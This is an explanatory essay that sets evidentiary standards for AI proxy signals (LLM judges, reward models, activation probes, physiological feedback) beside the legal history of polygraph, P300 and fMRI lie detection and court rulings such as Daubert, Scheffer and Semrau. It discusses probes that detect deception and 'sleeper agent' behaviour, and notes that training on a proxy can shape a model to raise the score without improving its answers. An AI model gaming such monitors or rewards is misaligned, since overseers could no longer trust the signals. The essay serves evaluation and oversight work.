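# Evidentiary standards for new proxy signals in AI evaluation and training

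## Proxy signals in AI development and three tests for lying

A proxy signal is a measurement that people use in place of the judgment or fact they care about, because the measurement is cheaper or faster to obtain. In artificial intelligence (AI) development, it usually stands in for a person's judgment, such as whether a chatbot's answer is good, whether a request is the first step of a cyberattack, or whether a model is being deceptive. Because human judgment is slow and expensive, AI labs increasingly rely on scores from other models, readings of a model's internal activity and, so far mainly in research, the bodily responses of the people who would otherwise give the judgment.

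A lab can use such a signal for evaluation or training. In evaluation, staff might compare two models by their scores, or software might block a request whose score is too high, but the model itself doesn't change. In training, the lab uses the signal as the reward, which is the score the model learns to increase. Because training changes the model in whatever way raises the score, whether or not its answers improve, a signal that is good enough for evaluation may still be a poor reward.

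Before either use, somebody has to decide whether to rely on the signal at all. Lawyers call the corresponding step admission. A judge decides whether to admit a piece of evidence, and only then does a jury consider how much weight it deserves. There is little settled practice for making the equivalent decision about AI signals. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found no standard procedure for deciding when a language model can replace human annotators, and no established criterion for how much agreement with people is enough. Courts have more experience, because for decades people have brought them techniques for detecting lies or hidden knowledge. Many of these techniques had impressive laboratory results, but US courts have mostly excluded them. The best-known examples are the polygraph, the P300 brain-wave test and fMRI brain scanning.

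### The signals that labs use

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, that grades outputs people would otherwise grade. Its operator writes a prompt with criteria or a rubric, adds the output, and gets back a score or a choice between two candidates. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, reports that judges now grade answers in health settings against criteria written by experts. Calderon and colleagues list many other uses, from labelling datasets to extracting findings from scientific papers. Judges are fast and do not tire, but they have known biases, such as favoring their own text.

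A reward model learns to predict human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns from their choices. It can then score any number of new answers without human input, and those scores can serve directly as the reward in training. Human comparisons are scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users ever click something like a thumbs-up. A reward model is two steps removed from answer quality, because it predicts a stated preference, which is itself a proxy for whether the answer was good.

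An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception or harmful intent, from a model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages over the tokens. If **x**ⱼ is the list for token *j*, **w** the weights, *b* a constant and *n* the number of tokens, then

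score = σ( (1/n) · Σⱼ **w**·**x**ⱼ + b ),

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights come from training on examples that already carry a label, harmful or harmless. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system acts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes of this family, most of them more elaborate, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, work that fed into the monitoring of Google's Gemini models.

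Probes add almost nothing to the cost of running a model because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas having a comparably capable LLM check every exchange could double the cost. The Google DeepMind team also tried using two thresholds, so that the probe alone decides the clear cases at either end and an LLM checks the ones in between. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists truthfulness, deception, high-stakes conversations and hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour among the things researchers have tried to detect with probes.

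Physiological signals from human raters are the newest candidates. Chang and colleagues had 59 crowd workers put questions to chatbots and used webcams to estimate where the workers were looking. Their website logged the gaze point about ten times a second, along with the mouse position, a behavioural signal used for the same purpose. From features such as reading time, a classifier predicted which of two answers the worker preferred, and the team used those predictions to train language models. In robot control, some researchers use brain signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) concerns error-related potentials, which are electrical responses in the brain when a person notices a mistake. These can provide a robot's reward while the person only watches.

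Much of the appeal of such responses is that they are involuntary, so nobody has to stop and fill in a form. The lie detector had a similar appeal because it was supposed to reveal information that the person being tested would not volunteer.

### The polygraph and the comparison question test

According to *Item Roles Explored in a Modified P300-Based CTP Concealed Information Test*, telling a liar from a truthful person without some aid is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. The most famous aid is the polygraph. The standard scientific account of it is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review that a committee of the US National Academies wrote mainly to assess security screening.

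A polygraph typically records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and how well the skin conducts electricity. Practitioners do not claim that any of this measures lying directly. One common theory is that lying causes psychological arousal, which changes the body in ways the sensors pick up. A single reading means little, because people differ and almost anyone attached to the machine is nervous. Every polygraph technique therefore compares the same person's reactions to different questions. The oldest technique compares reactions to "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" and "Is today Monday?" This seems a poor contrast, since an innocent person also has reason to react to an accusation. The comparison question test is meant to fix this by replacing the trivial question with an uncomfortable one. It runs roughly as follows.

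1. The examiner holds a pretest interview, which can last from half an hour to two hours or more, and goes through the questions with the examinee. Often there is a demonstration. The examinee picks a playing card, denies having picked each card in turn, and the examiner shows that the machine can find the lie. The point is to convince the examinee that the machine works, and some examiners cheat to make sure that it does.
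2. With the sensors attached, the examiner asks a series of yes/no questions. Relevant questions concern the matter under investigation, such as a burglary. Comparison questions concern some vaguer wrongdoing: "Have you ever stolen anything?" In the probable-lie version, the examiner steers people towards answering no, on the assumption that most of them are then lying. In the directed-lie version, the examiner openly tells them to give a false answer.
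3. The examiner, or a computer, compares the reactions to relevant and comparison questions. A common scheme gives each comparison on each channel a mark between +3 and −3 and adds up the marks.
4. The total goes against preset cut-offs, and the result is "deceptive", "not deceptive" or "inconclusive". In practice a strong reaction to a relevant question often leads to further questioning before anyone reaches a conclusion.

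The inference assumes that innocent people can deny the burglary with an easy mind and will worry more about the comparison question, while the burglar will worry more about the burglary. The interview is partly meant to create these worries. The National Research Council therefore considers it misleading to describe the examination as a purely physiological measurement, because the result depends on both the interview and the sensors. An LLM judge's prompt is roughly comparable to the interview. Calderon and colleagues found that different ways of prompting produced judges of different quality, so any judge that a lab admits has to be defined as a particular model with a particular prompt.

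### The concealed information test and the P300

The concealed information test, also known as the guilty knowledge test, is meant to detect whether a person recognises something that only the culprit and the investigators should know, rather than whether the person is lying.

*Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol* gives the example of a stolen diamond necklace. The examiner presents the necklace along with a watch, a bracelet and a brooch of similar value. The necklace is called the probe (unrelated to activation probes), and the other pieces are called the irrelevant items. The thief recognises the necklace and reacts to it more strongly than to the rest, while an innocent person sees it as just another piece of jewellery.

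The design has a built-in control that the comparison question test lacks. Suppose each set contains one true and four false details. Someone who knows nothing about the crime, and whose reactions fall at random, has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most strongly to the true detail in one set and a 1 in 125 chance of doing so in three sets in a row. But the examiner needs a specific event and several details that have stayed out of the news, so the test cannot screen employees for unspecified acts of espionage.

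Early versions relied on skin conductance and other bodily reactions. From the late 1980s researchers also tried brain waves, recorded with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). *A comment on Farwell (2012)* (Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2012) describes the P300 as a positive swing in voltage that appears between about 300 and 800 milliseconds after a person sees or hears something. Researchers usually produce it with an "oddball" sequence, in which a rare kind of event interrupts a run of common ones and draws a larger P300.

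The test exploits this by making the probe rare, but the probe is an oddball only to someone who can distinguish it from the other items. The thief sees the stolen necklace appear occasionally among irrelevant objects, while everyone else just sees a series of pieces of jewellery.

The brain-wave version adds a third kind of item, the target. The examiner tells the person in advance to press a different button whenever the target appears, which forces the person to pay attention. In a typical sequence, 70 percent of the items are irrelevant, 15 percent are probes and 15 percent are targets. Because the target is rare and the person has to notice it, the response to it also shows what that person's P300 looks like. The analyst can then check whether the response to the probe looks more like the response to the target or to the irrelevant items.

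Specialists disagree about what a target should be. In Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin's 1991 protocol, the targets were unrelated to the crime. Farwell, who later named the method "brain fingerprinting", came to prefer targets that are relevant to the crime and that the suspect already knows about. *Brain fingerprinting classification concealed information test detects US Navy military medical information*, a study in that tradition, treats the responses to such targets as a template for known, relevant information. Meijer and colleagues, including Donchin, reply that this is a different protocol and that only targets unrelated to the crime give a proper baseline. The choice matters because the analyst's verdict depends on a resemblance to the target response, and changing the target changes what that resemblance means.

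### fMRI lie detection

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a hospital-type scanner to track blood flow in the brain, not the firing of nerve cells. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for US judges, explains how brain activity affects the scanner's signal. When a region of the brain becomes more active, the oxygen in its blood first falls very slightly. Blood vessels then send in oxygen-rich blood, and this surge takes several seconds to peak. Haemoglobin without oxygen weakens the signal, so the surge makes the signal from that region stronger. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) response.

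Software divides the brain into thousands of cubes, each a few cubic millimetres, and compares the signal in each cube under two conditions. The differences are small, so participants have to repeat the same kind of task many times.

For lie detection, participants are instructed to lie in one condition and tell the truth in the other. In Daniel Langleben's studies at the University of Pennsylvania, students in the scanner saw playing cards and said whether they had seen a particular card. They lied about one card and told the truth about the rest. Frank Kozel's group had participants go into a room and take either a watch or a ring, then answer "no" in the scanner when asked about each item. This is a neat design because one of the two answers had to be false, but the outward response was the same both times. The experimenters could look for cubes that differed between the true "no" and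 the false one.

Researchers who used fMRI to study lying generally had no firm prediction about which brain regions would distinguish lies from truthful answers. After they found patterns, some interpreted them as a sign of greater mental effort during lying, and others as a sign of impulse control. An activation probe begins in much the same way. Its makers supply labelled examples, and the fitting procedure finds whatever weights separate them. Most of the fMRI studies also reported only group averages. Judging whether one person is lying requires a rule that turns a brain pattern into a yes or a no.

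### Scores, thresholds and errors

All of these methods produce a measure of the strength of evidence, and someone has to set the threshold for how much evidence is enough.

Take 100 people, of whom 50 are lying and 50 are telling the truth. The true positive rate is the share of the liars that the test flags; other names for it are sensitivity and hit rate. The false positive rate is the share of the truthful people that the test wrongly flags, and one minus this is the specificity. The National Research Council works through a hypothetical test at three different thresholds. Applied to the 100 people, its percentages come out like this:

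| Evidence needed to flag someone | Liars flagged, of 50 | Truthful people flagged, of 50 | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 25 | 6 | 50% | 12% |
| A middling amount | about 36 | about 14 | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| Little | 44 | 25 | 88% | 50% |

Every row shows the same test with a different threshold, which changes the kind of mistake it makes. In the top row, the test classifies 69 people correctly, 25 liars and 44 truthful people. In the bottom row, it also classifies 69 correctly, but these are 44 liars and 25 truthful people. Both results are "69 percent correct", although the test misses half the liars in the first case and wrongly flags half the truthful people in the second. A bare percentage of correct answers is therefore not much use to anyone deciding whether to rely on a test.

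Statisticians describe a test independently of its threshold by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve. The National Research Council calls this area the accuracy index; AI papers usually call it AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect test scores 1. The hypothetical test above has an index of 0.8, which means that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful person four times out of five.

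Where to put the threshold is a policy choice about which errors do more harm, and the index cannot settle it. The National Research Council found little awareness of this among the US agencies that ran polygraph programmes. Kramár and colleagues made the choice openly for their probes by picking thresholds that minimised a weighted combination of the two kinds of error, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary, harmless traffic. The frequency of real cases also matters, because when liars are rare, most of the people a test flags may be innocent.

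### How far the comparison holds

Each of the lie tests substituted a measurable quantity for a judgment that people find hard. The National Research Council describes the polygraph as a direct measure of physiological responses and an indirect indicator of whether someone is telling the truth. An activation probe likewise measures activations directly and deception, at best, indirectly. Of the three tests, fMRI is probably the most similar to a probe, since both are used to look for a pattern of internal activity that differs between known lies and known truths.

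Other signals fit the comparison with lie tests more loosely. Gaze tracking uses sensors on a person, as the polygraph does, but it measures the rater to grade a machine's answer, whereas a polygraph measures the person suspected of lying. An LLM judge uses no sensor, and its role is closer to that of the examiner who reads the polygraph chart than to the chart itself.

The largest difference is that a lab can copy a model, rerun it and look inside it. A suspect remembers the last test, and may be calmer or more tired at the next one. Polygraph examiners widely believe that people react differently to an examiner hired by their own lawyer than to one from the prosecution. With a model, a lab can hold everything fixed and change a single word. Reruns can even be exact. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, two families of open models, Llama and Qwen, produced activations for a given prompt that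 matched to the last bit when they ran in 32-bit arithmetic, however many inputs the computer processed together. Other numerical settings introduced small differences, but probes trained to read prompts under one setting could still read them under another. Reruns can diverge once the model starts writing, because a tiny numerical difference may change one word, which then becomes part of the model's input.

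This gives labs an advantage that polygraph researchers never had, and it makes a lack of testing harder to excuse. But it does not establish whether a signal measures what its users think it does, because a probe can consistently return the same score while measuring the wrong thing.

The AI case is harder in one respect. An examinee might practise for a polygraph test, but nobody can make thousands of small adjustments to the examinee's nervous system until the chart looks right. A lab that trains a model on a proxy signal does something close to that, whether or not it means to.

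## How courts ruled on the polygraph, brain waves and brain scans

A flaw in scientific evidence can affect its admissibility, which the judge decides, or its weight, which the jury decides. Suppose nobody has tested an expert's method on people over 50, and the defendant is 63. One judge may admit the testimony and let the opposing lawyer raise the problem in cross-examination. Another may decide that the method is too uncertain for this defendant and exclude the testimony. Much of the case law on lie detection concerns whether judges should exclude evidence with such flaws or let the jury weigh it.

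The side that offers evidence has to persuade the judge that it is reliable, so a judge who excludes a test may have concluded only that its supporters have not done enough to show that it is reliable, not that it is unreliable. Appeals courts usually check whether the trial judge misread the law or clearly misjudged the evidence, rather than deciding the matter afresh, and they may not consider studies that came out after the hearing. An appeals court that upholds an exclusion may therefore be holding only that a reasonable judge could have ruled that way on what was known at the time.

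### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

The first important US test for new scientific evidence came from a case about lie detection. At James Frye's murder trial, his lawyers tried to call an expert who had given him a deception test based on systolic blood pressure, a forerunner of the polygraph. They also offered to have the test repeated in court. The judge refused both requests, and Frye was convicted. In 1923 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction. It held that a scientific technique must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that physiologists and psychologists did not yet accept this one.

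The Frye standard is convenient for judges because they can ask what scientists think of a method without having to understand the science. But the result depends on which field they ask. Polygraph examiners accept the polygraph, so a judge who counts them will get a different answer from one who asks academic psychologists. The standard also excludes sound methods until the profession accepts them.

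In 1975 the Federal Rules of Evidence came into force. Rule 702, on expert witnesses, did not mention general acceptance, and in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) the Supreme Court held that it had replaced Frye in federal courts. The case was about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. The Court gave trial judges what it called a gatekeeping role, in which they have to examine the reasoning behind an expert's opinion and satisfy themselves that it is sound. It named four considerations, now known as the Daubert factors:

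1. whether anyone can test the technique, and whether anyone has;
2. whether the technique has been through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential error rate, and whether there are standards that control how people carry it out;
4. whether the relevant scientific field generally accepts it.

The factors are not all required, so a court can admit a technique that fails one. General acceptance is now the fourth factor and no longer decides admissibility on its own.

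Two later Supreme Court rulings added to this standard. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, and that appeals courts should defer to the trial judge on such questions. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), which involved an expert who examined failed tyres, extended gatekeeping from scientists to every kind of expert. An amendment in 2000 wrote the substance of these rulings into Rule 702. State courts can set their own standards, and some, including New York's, still use Frye.

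Rule 702 was amended again in 2023 because the line between admissibility and weight had blurred. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating the rule's requirements as questions of weight. They would admit an expert with thin data and leave the jury to decide how much the testimony was worth. The amended rule explicitly requires the side offering the expert to show the judge that the requirements are more likely than not met. The testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Because the last two requirements are separate, testimony based on a generally reliable method can still be excluded if the expert applied the method badly in that case.

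### The polygraph

For decades after Frye, most US courts automatically excluded polygraph results without looking at the evidence for the particular test. Daubert required federal judges to examine the method itself, which made automatic exclusion harder to defend, and some appeals courts dropped it.

The Supreme Court considered polygraph evidence in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman who worked as an informant on drug investigations, had a urine test that showed methamphetamine. An Air Force examiner had also given him a polygraph test, which indicated no deception when he denied having used drugs since joining the Air Force. Scheffer wanted to introduce the polygraph result at his court-martial, but a military rule banned all polygraph evidence. He argued that the ban violated his constitutional right to present a defence.

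He lost eight to one. Justice Clarence Thomas gave three reasons for the ban. First, scientists disagreed about whether polygraph evidence was reliable, with some estimates of accuracy near 90 percent and others little better than a coin toss. Second, it was the jury's job to decide who was telling the truth, and jurors might defer to the polygraph instead of judging for themselves. Third, every polygraph result would lead to a separate dispute at trial about the polygraph itself.

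Only the first reason had majority support. Four of the eight justices who voted against Scheffer declined to join the passages about juries and side trials. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote for the four, thought the argument about juries was based on too low an opinion of jurors, and he doubted that a total ban was wise. So the Court held that a legislature or rule-maker may ban polygraph evidence, given the scientific disagreement. It did not require a ban or decide how accurate the test is.

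The lone dissenter, Justice John Paul Stevens, noted that the Defense Department had itself run hundreds of thousands of polygraph examinations. He found it odd for the government to rely on the test while calling it too unreliable for an accused airman to use. Thomas replied that uses outside court differ in character and have less severe consequences than evidence in a criminal trial. This seems right, since a tool can be good enough for deciding whom to question further but too weak for deciding whom to imprison. But the argument defends the out-of-court use only if somebody has checked that the tool is good enough for it, and the National Research Council's later review of security screening was not reassuring on that point.

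In *United States v. Cordoba*, a trial judge examined the evidence for the polygraph and still excluded the test. The defendant said he had not known about cocaine in the van he was driving, and a polygraph result supported his account. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Daubert had ended its automatic ban and told the trial judge to hold a hearing. The judge excluded the test after that hearing, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in 1999. Researchers could test the polygraph and had published studies of it, so the first two factors favoured the defendant. But there were no controlling standards, scientists did not generally accept the test for use in court, and the error rate in real cases was unknown and, in the court's phrase, "not particularly capable of analyzing".

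An unknown error rate is more damaging than a high one, because a judge can tell a jury that a test is wrong one time in five but can't warn them about the size of an error nobody has measured. In *Cordoba*, the judges doubted that anyone could find out how often the test was wrong.

A minority of courts admit polygraph results, most commonly by stipulation, where both sides agree before the test that the result will be admissible. By the time of *Scheffer*, New Mexico was the only state that generally admitted results without such an agreement. Its supreme court reconsidered this policy in *Lee v. Martinez* (2004), taking the National Research Council's review into account, and kept it. The judges thought that the comparison question test had enough support to be admitted, and that remaining doubts could be raised in cross-examination. New Mexico also requires examiners to have a minimum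 level of training and experience, record the session and score the charts numerically. The side offering the result must disclose any earlier polygraph tests the person took in the matter.

The New Mexico judges considered largely the same research as judges elsewhere. They disagreed with those judges mainly about what to do with a test that works better than chance by an uncertain amount, and they thought jurors could cope with it.

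### Brain waves in Iowa, Oklahoma and India

Supporters of the P300 test have often cited the case of Terry Harrington, whom an Iowa jury convicted in 1978 of murdering a security guard. More than twenty years later, Lawrence Farwell, the inventor of "brain fingerprinting", tested Harrington and reported that his brain responses showed recognition of details of his alibi but not of the crime. Harrington asked for a new trial. The judge let Farwell testify and accepted the result as new evidence, but found that it would probably not have changed the verdict.

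In *Harrington v. State* (2003), the Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial because prosecutors had failed to hand over police reports about a different suspect. Harrington's case also included a P300 brain-wave test, but the court said it did not need that evidence to resolve the appeal and neither accepted nor rejected it. At most, a trial-level judge was willing to listen to the evidence, in a hearing with no jury.

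The ruling in *Slaughter v. State* (2005) was less favourable to the method, but it is also narrower than it looks. Jimmy Ray Slaughter was on death row in Oklahoma for two murders. His lawyers filed an affidavit in which Farwell described a test with a favourable result and promised a full report, which the court never received. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals held that Slaughter could have raised the matter in earlier proceedings and was now too late. It added that it had no real evidence of extensive testing, peer-reviewed support, a low error rate, objective standards or general acceptance, and that the method would not survive a Daubert analysis on the evidence it had. The court had very little material before it. It heard no expert testimony for and against the method, and it did not examine the laboratory studies.

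So neither decision is a considered appellate ruling on whether the P300 test works. In India, courts came much closer to deciding cases by brain waves. Forensic laboratories there adopted a technique called brain electrical oscillation signature profiling. The suspect sits silently, wearing electrodes, and listens to first-person statements about the crime while software looks for patterns that supposedly show a memory of committing it. The technique was supposed to distinguish people who had lived through an event from people who merely knew about it. That is a bolder claim than the one made for the P300 test, in which a response indicates at most that somebody recognises a detail, as a witness or newspaper reader might.

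In June 2008 a judge in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of killing her former fiancé with arsenic, relying in part on a brain-wave test. Within months, an expert committee chaired by the head of India's leading neuroscience institute concluded that the technique lacked a scientific basis and advised against using it in court.

In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India ruled that nobody may be forced to take a brain-wave test, a polygraph or a "truth serum" interview. The judges doubted the reliability of all three, but they based the ruling on the constitutional right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty. The state had argued that a bodily response is physical evidence, like a fingerprint. The judges disagreed, because the tests are meant to reveal what the person knows. Even when someone agrees to a test, the result is not admissible, since the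 person has no conscious control over the responses. Evidence that investigators later find with the test's help may be admissible.

The Indian court objected to the tests because the response is involuntary, the feature that attracts investigators to them. A more accurate test would not have changed the outcome, and might have made the intrusion worse.

### The three scans of Lorne Semrau

The most thorough court opinion on any of these techniques is Judge Jane Stranch's in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), written for the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee. Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that sent psychiatrists to see nursing-home patients in Tennessee and Mississippi. The psychiatrists circled a code on a log sheet for each visit, and the companies billed the government's Medicare programme. In July 2003 Medicare cut the Mississippi payment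 for the usual code from $37 to $23. Twenty days later, Semrau's company began billing Mississippi visits under a different code that paid $45. It did this for well over a year, even when the psychiatrists had circled the old code.

Fraud requires intent, and Semrau's defence was that the codes were confusing and he had billed in good faith. In late 2009 his lawyer contacted Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, a company that sold fMRI lie detection. Laken had invented and patented a version of the method, and he offered to test Semrau and testify without charge.

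Laken prepared neutral questions ("Is today Tuesday?") as a baseline and control questions to fill space. He and the lawyer also prepared specific questions about the alleged fraud, such as whether Semrau had used the higher code to cheat Medicare. A display in the scanner showed Semrau each question and, for the specific questions, an instruction to lie or tell the truth. Two scans of about sixteen minutes each were planned, one on the billing codes and the other on separate charges about billing for AIMS tests, which check patients for involuntary movements. The results are shown below alongside the jury's eventual decisions.

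| Scan | Subject | Result | Jury's verdict on that subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 30, 2009, early morning | Billing codes | Not deceptive | Guilty on three counts |
| Same morning, after a short break | AIMS tests | Deceptive | Not guilty |
| January 12, 2010, evening | AIMS tests, shorter questions | Not deceptive | Not guilty |

Laken blamed the second result on fatigue, which Semrau had complained of, and ran the third scan to replace it. His report described a finding like the third as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person". The table does not show which scans were right, because a jury's verdict does not prove what Semrau was thinking. But if the prosecution and defence had each picked a scan from that first morning, both scans would have pointed away from the eventual verdict.

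Magistrate Judge Tu Pham held a two-day hearing on whether Laken could testify. According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, he first found that Laken was qualified as an expert. Laken testified that studies had found accuracy between 86 and 97 percent. Under cross-examination he conceded that accuracy had unexpectedly dropped to 71 percent in his own 2009 study of a mock sabotage, which was meant to be more realistic than earlier studies. He also said that the method had "a huge false positive problem" and misclassified truthful people as liars some 60 to 70 percent of the time. In one study, truthful people were correctly identified in just 6 percent of cases. In another, accuracy fell by almost 25 percentage points when people became tired, which Laken said could happen after about two scans.

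Pham recommended exclusion and the trial court agreed, so the jury never heard from Laken. On appeal, Stranch went through the factors. The first two partly favored Semrau, because researchers could test the theory, had tested it in the laboratory, and had published some of the work in peer-reviewed journals. The government noted, however, that most of the supporting research came from Laken himself.

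The test failed on the third factor because nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory. In the studies, volunteers pretended to steal a ring or a watch and could earn a little money if their lie went undetected. Laken agreed that he knew of no research on people accused of real crimes. Semrau was facing prison, and the questions were about conduct that had gone on for years and ended several years before the scan. No research had examined what a long-term lie looks like in the scanner. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified against the method, said that Laken's error rates were based on almost no data and did not apply to Semrau. He also disputed Laken's claim that a "deceptive" result had only a 6 percent chance of being right, which was based on a statistical error.

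Semrau's lawyers objected that Pham had invented the distinction between the laboratory and the real world. Stranch answered that the distinction came from the researchers. The paper on the mock sabotage warned that the study did not match the jeopardy of real testing. It was also doubtful that anyone could do the real-world research, because often only the suspect knows the truth. The lack of real-world testing also counted against the method under the remaining factors, because there could hardly be established standards for a use that nobody had studied, or general acceptance of it.

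The test also failed because of how Laken had applied it. Semrau was 63, and the studies had covered people from 18 to 50. Laken had assumed that age didn't matter because he had seen no effect within that range, but he admitted that the effect on a 63-year-old was unknown. The third scan was a bigger problem, because no study that Laken had performed or cited seemed to have used a best-of-three procedure. Pham had wondered whether a fourth scan would have shown deception again. Laken explained away the second result by saying that the method usually classifies truthful people as deceptive, but that reasoning could justify retesting anyone until they passed.

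A separate rule would have kept the evidence out even if the science had been better. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of confusing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The court gave several grounds:

- Semrau's side had arranged the test without telling the prosecution, which could neither suggest questions nor watch. Semrau had risked nothing, because nobody would have heard of a failed test.
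- Earlier decisions had warned against using lie detection merely to make a witness more believable, especially in a case that depends on credibility.
- The result applied to all the answers on a subject taken together. Laken conceded that Semrau could have lied on some of the important questions and still passed, and he could not say on how many.

The last of these would matter even if the reading were correct. The jury had to judge dozens of separate acts, and it found Semrau guilty on three and not guilty on most. A finding that he was truthful overall is consistent with that verdict, so it would not have helped the jury decide whether he was guilty of any particular act.

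Stranch wrote that a judge might one day find such a technology good enough. On the day of the ruling, Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the decision right given what was then known about fMRI lie detection. *More on Semrau* (2012) welcomed the court's recognition that describing a test's errors takes two numbers, but said the opinion could have been clearer about which error rate mattered for what.

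Other judges had already excluded fMRI evidence on simpler grounds. In *Wilson v. Corestaff Services* (2010), a New York employment case, the plaintiff wanted Laken to testify that a key witness was truthful. The judge applied Frye and excluded the testimony because credibility is for the jury to decide, and because even a quick look at the literature showed that the method was not generally accepted. In August 2012, a month before the Semrau decision, a Maryland judge excluded fMRI evidence that might have helped a murder defendant. *fMRI and Lie Detection*, by the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, reports that he also relied on the lack of general acceptance.

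### Why DNA evidence got in

Semrau's lawyers had a good precedent in *United States v. Bonds* (1993), in which the same appeals court admitted DNA evidence when it was new and wrote that every useful new development must have its first day in court. *Bonds* was one of the first appeals to apply *Daubert*.

The defendants in Bonds attacked the FBI's DNA statistics and laboratory practice, and the judges themselves were troubled by how the FBI had calculated its error rate and by the lack of external blind tests. They still admitted the evidence, because the error rate was one factor among several and the criticisms affected how much weight the evidence deserved, not whether it was admissible. It looks inconsistent for a court to accept DNA evidence with an uncertain error rate in 1993 and then count an uncertain error rate against Semrau's evidence in 2012.

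DNA evidence differs from lie detection mainly in what researchers could check. They can test a DNA laboratory by sending it blood from people whose identity is known and counting the wrong answers. The FBI had done too little of this, but the method was obvious, and more testing would fill the gap because a test sample is much like a sample from a crime scene. In lie detection research, the known cases are pretend thefts, and there is no obvious way to infer from them how well the technique works in real cases.

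Stranch also quoted the passage in *Scheffer* where Thomas contrasts a DNA analyst, who tells jurors something they could not find out for themselves, with a polygraph examiner, who gives a second opinion on whether a witness is truthful, which is the jurors' job to decide. Only four justices signed that passage, so it was not a holding of the Supreme Court.

### Reasons about science and reasons about trials

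A lie detector that was never wrong would resolve the objections about the unknown error rate, the lack of general acceptance, the untested age group and the fear of endless retesting, because these concerned the state of the science. Selvi's objection to compulsion would still apply in full, as would the view, held by some, that jurors rather than instruments should decide whom to believe.

Some objections belong partly to each group. Thomas worried about the polygraph's "aura of infallibility", which does harm only to the extent that people trust the test more than they should. The complaint about secret testing is partly about how lawyers treat each other and partly statistical. Suppose a test wrongly clears a liar 30 percent of the time. If a guilty defendant can take it three times in private, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about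 66 percent. A jury that sees only the pass, and hears that the test clears liars 30 percent of the time, will give the pass far too much weight. New Mexico addresses this directly by requiring disclosure of earlier tests. Stipulation also helps, because a person who has agreed in advance to be bound by the result cannot hide a failure.

The long list of exclusions is weaker evidence that the tests do not work than it first appears, because several of the decisions rested on other grounds. The court decided *Harrington* on police reports. The exclusion in *Slaughter* was based on a missed deadline and a missing report, and the judge in *Corestaff* relied first on the jury's role. In *Semrau*, the Rule 403 grounds were enough by themselves. *Cordoba* and the first half of *Semrau* deal most directly with the science, and in both the judges found that nobody could state how often the test was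 wrong in real use. This is a weaker finding than that the test was inaccurate, but it was enough to exclude the test because the people offering it had the burden of proof.

### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so it may not cover software output presented without one. If a facial recognition specialist testifies about a match, the judge has to examine the method, but it is unclear whether the rule applies when a police officer who only ran the software reports the same match. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. It would hold machine-generated evidence to Rule 702's requirements whenever the same evidence from a human expert would have to meet them.

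Furman reports that some people saw no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that AI evidence was already turning up without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the advisory committee preferred a redraft limited to artificial intelligence. Under it, the side offering the output would have to give notice and bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. Other proof would be enough only in exceptional circumstances.

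According to the committee's explanatory note for the redraft, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, whether the output can be reproduced, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. Some of these concerns resemble the problems with Semrau's evidence. Under the note, a judge should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain how it works, but an expert can overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

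None of this is in force. The committee decided to consult technologists before publishing the redraft. The law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the earliest the rule could take effect was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium on the draft for October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project.

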